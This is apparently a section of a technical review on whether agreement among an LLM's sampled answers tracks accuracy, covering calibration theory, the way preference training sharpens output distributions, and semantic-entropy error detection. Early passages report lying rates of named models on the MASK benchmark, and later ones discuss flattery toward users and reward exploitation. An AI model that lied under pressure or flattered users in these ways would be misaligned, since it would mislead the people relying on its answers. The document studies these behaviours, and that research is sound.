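Two models can both lie in 10% of single runs but differ in how many prompts they lie on at least once in ten runs. If a model lies in a random 10% of runs on every prompt, its chance of ten runs without a lie is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so it lies at least once on about 65% of prompts. A model that always lies on 10% of prompts and never on the rest lies at least once on 10% of prompts.

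Post-training can narrow a model's behavior in a way that would produce such a gap. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, a model lies in 60% of runs on 20 of them, in 40% of runs on another 20, and never on the other 60. Its single-run lying rate is 20%, and its Lying@10 is about 40%, because ten runs almost always include a lie on each of the first 40 prompts. Then suppose post-training makes the model always do what it previously did most often on each prompt, so it lies on every run for the first 20 prompts and never on the others. The single-run rate is still 20%, but Lying@10 falls from about 40% to 20%.

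For some purposes, the lower score reflects an improvement. Someone who wants a false press statement can rerun a prompt until the model writes one, and this now works on fewer prompts. But a user who checks a suspicious answer by asking again is worse off, because every run now repeats a lie that another run could have exposed before the change.

The published results show how much lies cluster on particular prompts. The last column below gives the Lying@10 we would expect if a model were equally likely to lie on every prompt and the runs were independent.

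| Model | Lies, one run | Lying@10 | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 57.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 99.7% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 100.0% |

Lies would cluster to some extent in any model, since some prompts apply more pressure than others and examples without a belief can never count as lies. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small Qwen model is more informative. They lied at almost the same rate in single runs, but their Lying@10 scores are 15.6 points apart because Claude's lies fell on fewer prompts. Lying@10 alone would therefore make Claude look much more honest.

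The link between computation and lying was also weaker on Lying@10 than on one run. Ren and colleagues conclude that when larger models are honest, they are honest more consistently. The same pattern would appear if larger models' output simply varied less. MASK includes only post-trained models, so its results don't exclude this explanation. Errors by the judging model also complicate the comparison. If it wrongly labeled a random 2% of runs as lies, about 18% of prompts would have at least one false label in ten runs. Publishing the number of lies in the ten runs for each prompt would show whether a model lies occasionally on many prompts or always on a few.

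### Training a model to admit uncertainty

Repeated samples can also provide training targets. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, define an honest model as one that answers a question when it knows the answer and admits when it doesn't. They drew ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and checked them against the answer key. Their main experiments used Llama 2 Chat 13B.

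Their multi-sample method turns all ten answers into training examples, replacing each wrong one with a refusal. If nine answers are right and one is wrong, the model trains on nine correct answers and one apology for not being able to answer. The model thus learns how reliable it is on that question from the proportion of refusals. A simpler method decides once per question, training the model on a correct answer if at least one of the ten is right and on a refusal otherwise.

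Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on new TriviaQA questions. Among questions that the original model had failed and the trained model still couldn't answer correctly, the multi-sample model refused 67.7%, and the model trained with the simpler method refused 47.7%. The multi-sample model also refused 15.9% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, and overall accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%.

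The behaviour carried over to other question sets. Yang and colleagues designed 1,000 questions about scientific literature from 2023 to be beyond the model's knowledge, and the multi-sample model refused 86.2% of them by the same measure. It refused only 9.4% of 1,000 questions whose answers it very probably knew. It also refused 24.4% of the questions in another dataset, Non-AmbigQA, that the original model had answered correctly, so the extra caution lost a larger share of correct answers there. GPT-4's ratings of its helpfulness on other tasks barely changed, from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

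The target in this method is the share of correct answers, not agreement. Ten identical wrong answers produce ten refusals, so the method does not reward a repeated falsehood. But if the sampled model has lost diversity, most questions yield ten right answers or ten wrong ones, and the model can no longer learn much about degrees of uncertainty from the proportions. A question that used to get the right answer four times in ten may now produce only refusals.

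Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, use agreement more directly. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to state a numerical confidence with each answer. For each training question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and calculated the agreement. The target answer was the model's most common one, whether or not it was right. The target confidence was the accuracy of the most common answers across all questions with the same agreement, plus a little random noise. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, an agreement of 80% might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, so the model learns to state a confidence of about 0.35.

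They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's error fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed across the three training datasets, as expected when the answers come from the model itself.

Transfer to new subjects was weaker. After training on all three datasets together, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones, and calibration improved on both. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but calibration error worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. The relationship a model learns between agreement and accuracy on one kind of question may not hold on another.

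Training models to state their confidence as a number also did not make them better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on the choice did not improve the stated numbers. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks improved both, but for Llama it produced better stated numbers and worse choices than training on choices alone.

Steyvers and colleagues also tried using raw agreement as the training target. AUROC was about the same, but calibration error on GSM8K was 0.37 instead of 0.04, because raw agreement overstated accuracy and the model learned to do the same. Correcting the agreement scores requires an answer key for the training questions, but not for later questions.

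This correction can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the samples agree equally on both. Suppose diversity loss has raised agreement to 100% on every training question, and 60% of the answers are right, so every target is 0.6. A model that learns to output 0.6 each time is calibrated on such questions, but its AUROC is 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues found a disproportionate number of questions with perfect agreement and discarded many of them to balance the training set. This gives the less certain questions more weight, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones where agreement is perfect.

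### Consistency as a training objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency in general. Standard training scores each reply separately, but some failures are visible only when one compares replies. If a model agrees with whichever opinion the user expresses, each reply may look reasonable alone. They therefore propose a consistency function, $\phi$, that scores a set of prompts and replies together. For this kind of flattery, two prompts would ask the same question but state different user preferences, and $\phi$ would be 0 if the answers matched and −1 if they did not. One way to train on it is to maximize

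$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency.

Most of Pres and colleagues' examples compare answers to related prompts, which is a more demanding test than repeating the same prompt. A model may give the same false answer every time it is asked a question, but contradict that answer when asked other questions. They also extend the idea to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour, which have to match how it behaves.

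One objection is that a model can be perfectly consistent while repeating a falsehood. For two samples from the same prompt, the expected value of $\phi$ is the chance that the replies match, minus one. If the model gives three years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that is 0.46 − 1, or −0.54. The expected value reaches its maximum of 0 when all the probability is on one year, whether or not that year is correct. From this starting point, the consistency term raises the probability of the 60% answer and lowers the other two, even if the 60% answer is wrong. Used alone, it would produce self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample.

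Pres and colleagues do not propose using a consistency score alone, or making models perfectly consistent. They warn that a model could satisfy the score with unhelpful answers, such as ones too cautious to contradict each other, and they include $\mathcal{L}$ to prevent trivial solutions. How well this answers the objection depends on what $\mathcal{L}$ contains. Correct answers or rewards for correctness would penalize a repeated falsehood. But they also allow $\mathcal{L}$ to be a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which does not help if the reference model already favours the falsehood. They cite evidence that consistency training can amplify flattery in models built to flatter.

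For calibration, Pres and colleagues do use ground truth. The model states the probability $q$ that it will answer a question correctly, and the consistency function compares $q$ with the share of its sampled answers that are correct. They use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. A model that repeats a falsehood in all ten samples therefore scores best by stating a confidence of zero. This answers the objection only for questions with an answer key, because, as they note, the model cannot compute correctness itself.

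## Theory: why agreement can track accuracy in a base model, and why post-training can break the link

In a base model, the share of samples giving an answer can match the chance that the answer is right, even though the model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text and not to produce agreement. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, part proof and part conjecture, based on the loss that developers minimise in pre-training. Preference training and RLVR have different objectives, and the mathematics of preference training in particular points towards overconfidence.

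### Calibration over meanings

A collapsing function, $B$, maps each reply to one of a finite set of answers. In the theory, $B$ can be any such function, but the useful ones group replies by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The model's probability for answer $k$ to question $x$, written $\pi_x(k)$, is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that $B$ maps to $k$, as in the weighted form of semantic entropy.

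Let $k^*$ be the answer with the highest total. Its probability, $\pi_x(k^*)$, is the confidence that agreement estimates. The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$\Pr\big(\text{the correct answer is } k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*)=c\big)=c.$$

The condition covers only the top answer, and it averages over questions. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its top answer to each question in a set, half of them about history and half about chemistry. It could be right on all the history questions and only 40% of the chemistry questions, and still be calibrated on the set.

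A calibrated model also ranks its answers better than chance if its confidence varies between questions. Suppose it is 60% confident on 50 questions and 80% confident on another 50. It gets 30 right and 20 wrong at the lower confidence, and 40 right and 10 wrong at the higher one, which gives an AUROC of 0.62.

### An easy reduction in training loss

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which for a single answer $y$ is $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, the sum of the losses on its tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues ask what would happen if a model were 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. One could improve it without teaching it any facts. Multiply the probability of every text that gives the top answer by 9/14, then rescale so that everything adds up to one. The top answer's total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the different wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities.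 On these questions the average loss falls by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023 \text{ nats}.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to $B$ if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. An adjustment can be any rule that scales the top answer's probability by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

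The proof doesn't show that training reaches this point, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible one, and they cite a theorem that partly supports it. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can barely reduce the loss of the lowest-loss network in a slightly larger family. Actual training may not find that network, so this step remains an assumption.

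The assumption is more plausible because developers monitor a language model's loss on text held out from training and stop before it starts to rise. People who train image classifiers usually care more about the error rate, and often continue after the loss on held-out images has begun to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues think this difference explains why some image classifiers are badly overconfident, while the base language models they tested were calibrated when answering directly.

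### Why the model has to predict its own answer

The adjustment changes the probabilities of whole answers, but a language model can directly control only the probabilities of the next token. Suppose half of its replies to a question begin with "It's" and half with "Perhaps". The top answer follows in 90% of the replies that begin with "It's" and 50% of those that begin with "Perhaps", so 70% of all replies give it. To lower this to 60% in the way described above, the model has to reduce the share of replies that begin with "It's" from 50% to 45%.

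Let $g$ be the chance that the reply will end in the top answer, given the text so far, and let $w$ be the scaling factor, here 9/14. Then the new probability of a token is

$$p'(\text{token})=p(\text{token})\times\frac{1-(1-w)\,g_{\text{after}}}{1-(1-w)\,g_{\text{before}}}.$$

For "It's", $g$ is 0.7 before the token and 0.9 after it, which gives 0.45. To make the right tokens less likely, the model therefore needs an estimate of its own final answer before it writes the first word, and must update that estimate with every token.

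Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment if these estimates were available to it. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that it is easy to learn, which leaves a second gap in the argument. Because the estimates concern only what the model will answer, not what is correct, one can test whether they are available without an answer key, by training a small add-on to the model to output the distribution of its final answers directly from the question.

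The theory leads to three predictions:

- *Direct answers.* Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence, because they can usually predict which answer they are about to give.
- *Post-training.* There is no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because the proof depends on the cross-entropy loss. It isn't ruled out either. Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, so the argument for calibration continues to apply there.
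- *Chain of thought.* Writing out reasoning before answering can break calibration even in a base model. On a hard maths problem the model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, which is the whole point of doing it.

Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments broadly support all three predictions, but these hold only for questions that resemble the training data. Cross-entropy compares the model with the answers in its training text, so where the text is systematically wrong, a model that fits it well will be confidently wrong too. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning likewise calibrates a model, at best, to the answers in its examples.

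### What preference training aims at

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. It is possible to calculate exactly which distribution of answers would maximise this:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rewrites the objective for any distribution $\pi$ as $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ scores highest. DPO has the same optimum.

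For two answers, $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

In this formula, the change in the odds depends on which answer is correct only if the reward does.

The penalty preserves some variety, as intended. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that without it, the optimum could be a single answer even if others had the same reward. The penalty keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model could give, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. But an answer with a probability of one in a million is very unlikely to appear in ten samples.

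### Preference collapse

RLHF usually infers rewards from people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, the reward gap $r(a)-r(b)$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the formula for the optimum and obtain

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

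They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of the preferred answer to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, then at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty, which combines two terms. One rewards entropy, or variety, and the other rewards text that is likely under the reference model. Because $\beta$ multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from the reference also lowers the reward for variety. To match a population's preferences exactly, the entropy term would need a weight of 1, at least ten times the usual weight. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights.

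Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear. They derive it differently. At $\beta=1$, the formula doesn't sharpen people's preferences, but it still multiplies their odds by the reference model's odds. If people are evenly split between two answers and the reference model favours one of them by 99 to 1, so does the trained model. This happens even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, because the imbalance comes from the reference model.

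Xiao and colleagues checked how unevenly two reference models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, divide probability between responses. They generated two random responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference models very often gave nearly all of the probability to one response, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length are responsible, since each extra token makes a text less probable. If so, the problem should be smaller for short factual answers than for essays.

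GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and show that the optimum isn't multimodal under common settings. When $\beta$ is low, small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$ the better one becomes $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. Even with unlimited computation, good data and perfect optimization, training would put nearly all the probability on a single answer, because doing so maximizes the objective.

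RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so the exponential term cancels in the ratio of any two correct answers' probabilities, and they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If a problem has two valid solutions and the reference model gives one 99 times as often as the other, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Some researchers instead blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, supposedly concentrates on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL covers all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is true only when the model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match the whole target under either version, so the result depends on the target's shape. The optimum has a different formula under forward KL, but it can also concentrate on one answer.

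### Two questions, ten samples

Suppose, for example, that a question has two possible answers and 60% of people believe the first. The base model has learned from their writing and gives that answer in 60% of samples. Similar people then compare the two answers for preference training, and 60% prefer the first. For a second question, the split is 80% to 20% at each of these steps. The base model is calibrated, so its more common answer is right on 60% of questions like the first and 80% of questions like the second.

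At $\beta=0.1$, the fine-tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the 10th power of the odds from people's preferences. Both sets of odds are the same here, so the result is the original odds to the 11th power. For the first question, $1.5^{11}$ is about 86.5, so the 60% answer rises to 98.9%. For the second, $4^{11}$ is more than four million, so the 80% answer rises to almost 100%.

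The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$. "Unanimous" is the chance that ten samples all match. The last column gives the AUROC of ten-sample agreement on a set with equal numbers of each kind of question.

| $\beta$ | Power of the odds | 60% answer becomes | Unanimous | 80% answer becomes | Unanimous | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 60% | 1% | 80% | 11% | 0.61 |
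| 1 | 2 | 69.2% | 3% | 94.1% | 55% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 77.1% | 7% | 98.5% | 86% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 91.9% | 43% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 98.9% | 89% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 101 | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 0.50 |

At every value of $\beta$, the exact probabilities still put the two questions in the right order, and someone who could read them could restore calibration by relabelling 98.9% as 60%. But at $\beta=0.1$, ten sampled answers to the first question all match about 89% of the time, and ten to the second almost always do, so agreement is usually the same for both questions. It therefore separates right answers from wrong ones hardly better than guessing. The model's top answers are still right on 70% of the questions, but its mean confidence is over 99%, so it is overconfident by about 29 percentage points.

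Drawing more samples helps if the alternative answer is not too improbable. With 100 samples, at least one reply to the first question would differ from the majority about two times in three. At $\beta=0.01$, however, the alternative answer has a probability below one in $10^{17}$, so no practical number of samples would include it.

Sharpening doesn't worsen the ranking right away. Down to a $\beta$ of about 0.5, it moves the two questions' probabilities further apart, so ten samples still separate them at least as well, even though the model is already about 18 points overconfident. The difference becomes too small to see only when both probabilities approach 100%. A rise in overconfidence is therefore an earlier sign of sharpening than a fall in AUROC.

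Forward KL delays the change in this example but does not prevent it. At $\beta=0.1$, its optimum gives the 60% answer a probability of 91.5%, and ten samples all agree about 41% of the time. At $\beta=0.01$, the probability reaches 99.0%.

### How far the example applies

The example assumes that raters prefer an answer exactly as often as the base model gives it. This is reasonable for a misconception that raters share with the writers of the training text, but it fails if raters look things up. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer two-thirds of the time and the right one a third of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the right answer overtakes the wrong one once 52% of raters prefer it, because the formula multiplies the base model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the 10th power. If 60% prefer it, its probability rises from 33% to about 97%. Agreement rises as it did in the earlier example,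 but here accuracy rises too.

A small majority of raters can therefore push the model almost all the way to a true answer or a false one. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that following the majority is sometimes useful. Raters in the preference dataset they used disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that may have been due to carelessness rather than real differences of opinion. Sharpening removes such noise much as a majority vote would.

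RLVR is the clearest case of a reward that tracks truth. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of being right by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A correct answer that the base model gave only 10% of the time would rise to 99.96%. (If the reward went to whatever answer most of the model's own samples gave, the same formula would strengthen that answer instead, right or wrong.)

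Preferences about style don't have to affect agreement. Suppose the base model gives answer $a$ 60% of the time and answer $b$ 40% of the time, and half of the replies giving each answer are polite. If raters care only about politeness, the reward multiplies both answers' totals by the same factor. The optimal model is nearly always polite, but still gives $a$ 60% of the time. Measured by wording, its replies are much less diverse, but the semantic clusters have the same probabilities as before. Those probabilities would change if raters also preferred a confident tone and the model used that tone more often for its most common answer.

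Real training also stops short of the optimum. If each training step multiplied every answer's probability by $\exp(\eta r)$, for some small $\eta$, and then rescaled, $k$ steps without a KL penalty would produce exactly the distribution that is optimal for $\beta=1/(\eta k)$. In this idealised case, a short training run would land in one of the upper rows of the table, and further training would move it down. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias they describe, but argue that it can't remove the bias, because the model is still moving towards a biased target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

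*SAGE* (2026) lists several recent RLVR methods that remove the penalty, and others that gradually weaken it or replace reverse KL with forward KL. These changes can make the model more likely to find a correct answer in many attempts, but they often make training unstable, which can lower accuracy on a single attempt or lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Without a penalty, the formula for the optimum no longer applies. Any split of the probability between correct answers earns the same reward, so the result depends on the path training takes.

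A strong penalty can also leave a model solving fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same penalty left the diversity score at 0.10, and the model solved 20.7% of problems within eight attempts. A method that used no penalty and rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training solved 81.6% of the MathIR problems, but its diversity score was 0.04. Holding a model close to its starting point preserves variety only if the model had variety at the start, and it also preserves the model's mistakes.

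Another limitation of the formula is that it gives the best distribution for each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answer to one question without affecting any other. But all prompts share the same parameters, and users ask questions that never came up in training. Training on checked answers could teach a model skills that make it more accurate on new questions. It could also teach the model to commit to its most likely answer everywhere, including on questions where that answer is wrong. The formula allows for both effects on questions outside the training set and doesn't show which is larger.

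## Tests on fixed models: how well agreement detects errors

In theory, how well agreement predicts accuracy depends on how developers trained the model, and it may not predict accuracy at all. Researchers can test this for a particular model without knowing how it was trained. They collect one answer to each of many questions and mark it right or wrong. They then sample more answers to each question, compute an uncertainty score from those samples, and use the AUROC to measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones.

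### Short factual answers

Kuhn and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model they tested answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten samples for each question had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. The CoQA samples usually contained only one or two meanings whether the model was right or wrong, so right and wrong answers often had the same count.

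These results come from favourable conditions. OPT had no post-training to narrow its answers, and TriviaQA answers are very short. Kuhn and colleagues also marked leniently, counting an answer as right if its overlap with the reference answer, based on the longest sequence of words the two shared, was above 0.3. They report that stricter criteria gave similar results.

Farquhar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) applied semantic entropy to more models and longer texts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for medical readers, notes that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence did. Letting the model decline the most uncertain questions also raised its accuracy on the rest. The review recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical work, reasoning that an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. The gate's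 safety would depend on whether these results carry over to other tasks and how often the samples agree on a wrong answer.

### Results on other tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 scores on four tasks, using three post-trained models: Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. The "answer length" column uses the number of tokens in the answer as an uncertainty score.

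| Task | What counts as an error | Semantic entropy | Answer length | Best of the 46 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA: short questions based on Wikipedia | A wrong answer | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| NonExistentRefusal: questions about invented things | Accepting that the thing exists | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| LongWiki: long answers on Wikipedia topics | Too few supported claims, or too many unsupported ones | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
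| RAGTruth: summaries and answers based on a supplied text | Any statement that the text does not support | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy was moderately useful on short factual questions and little better than guessing on long answers. On RAGTruth, it was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.32 for the Mistral model. Answers with unsupported statements tended to vary less across samples than answers without them.

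Two features of RAGTruth may help explain this. Its answers average nearly 200 tokens, and clustering whole replies works poorly at that length. The task also counts a true statement as an error if the supplied text doesn't support it, and a model that adds a familiar fact from memory may well add it in every sample.

Length alone was a better predictor of unsupported statements on this task. For the larger Llama model, the share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the 46 scores. Among answers of similar length, however, token count did little better than chance.

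Even a score that uses outside evidence does not find every error. Agnimo and colleagues used AlignScore, a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another, to compare each answer with the relevant Wikipedia page. Its AUROC was 0.81 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.67 on LongWiki. On long answers, the best uncertainty scores came close to AlignScore without using reference text.

Which score works best depends heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues compared the scores' rankings across settings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings for the same model on different tasks had an average $\tau$ of only 0.09 to 0.13. Rankings for different models on the same task were more similar, with a $\tau$ of about 0.7 on the two Wikipedia tasks and about 0.3 on the other two. A developer who picks a score because it worked on short questions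 has little reason to expect it to work on summaries. The three models are small and date from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can be well above 0.5 even when most of the lowest-entropy answers are wrong. This can happen when a model makes many errors. On PreciseWikiQA, for example, the smaller Llama model got 93% of the answers in the test wrong.

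### Wrong answers that never vary

An average AUROC combines errors that agreement can detect with errors it can't. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the two separately. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature 0, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to check whether each had the same meaning as the original. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 did, and inconsistent otherwise.

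Because the sampling temperature is low, this definition of self-consistent errors includes some where the model still gave another answer a noticeable probability. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and one other answer 10%. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer only about 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples would give it about 83% of the time.

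Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). On TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

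This trend doesn't show why the errors repeat. All nine models had gone through post-training, which may have reduced diversity more in the larger ones. The larger models may instead have learned more misconceptions thoroughly. Separating these explanations requires comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes.

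They found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This counts against widely shared misconceptions as the main explanation, because we might expect more overlap if the errors came mostly from falsehoods common in web text. But the Llama model is five times larger and probably knows the right answer to many of these questions, so two models of equal size would be a fairer comparison.

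To measure how hard self-consistent and inconsistent errors are to detect, Tan and colleagues built a separate test set for each, containing right answers and only that kind of wrong answer. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
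| P(True): the probability the model gives to its answer being true, when asked | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe: a small network trained to spot errors from the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fell in all four models tested, from 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The figure of 0.46 is partly a result of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning, so every wrong answer in the set has a semantic entropy of zero. None can rank as more uncertain than a right answer. At best, a wrong answer ties with a right answer that also scores zero, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore half the share of right answers that score zero, so it can't exceed 0.5, however well semantic entropy detects other errors.

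On this reading, an AUROC of 0.46 implies that about 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy. This is only approximate, because two of the eight results for semantic entropy were slightly above 0.5, so some self-consistent errors must have had a score above zero. This can happen if the ten samples used to compute the score were not among the 15 used to select the errors, or if the score used the model's probabilities without rescaling them.

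The results for the other methods in the table are more informative, because those methods don't compare samples and the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that they fail. They still did much worse on these errors. A model tends to give the wrong answers a high probability and to say they are correct when asked. Even a probe, a network trained on the model's internal activations, had more trouble telling them from right answers. A single model provides limited evidence about errors it makes every time, and adding a second model's activations to the probe improved the results.

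*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images. In its examples of wrong short answers, repeated samples produced the same few words, so semantic entropy was zero. Another score, Max Entropy, ranked these answers among the most uncertain. The examples are hand-picked, and the paper also includes cases where the best method failed, but they show that a model's probabilities can contain signs of doubt even when its samples are identical.

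### Varied answers that are all right

Agreement can also be low when every answer is right, because some questions have several good answers. If a model is asked ten times to name a continent and names five continents twice each, agreement is 20%. Agreement would also be 20% if the model gave five different years twice each for the date of a shipwreck, though at most one of those years could be right.

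Sampled answers can vary because of the question itself (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to expect an error. Semantic entropy measures the total variation, so it doesn't separate the two.

Sampled answers can differ in meaning without any of them being wrong. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) give the example of the question "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all of these answers has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake, while a model that repeats the same nonsense has low semantic entropy. They instead propose PROBAR, the share of sampled answers that a judge finds adequate to the question, whatever they mean. PROBAR is 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

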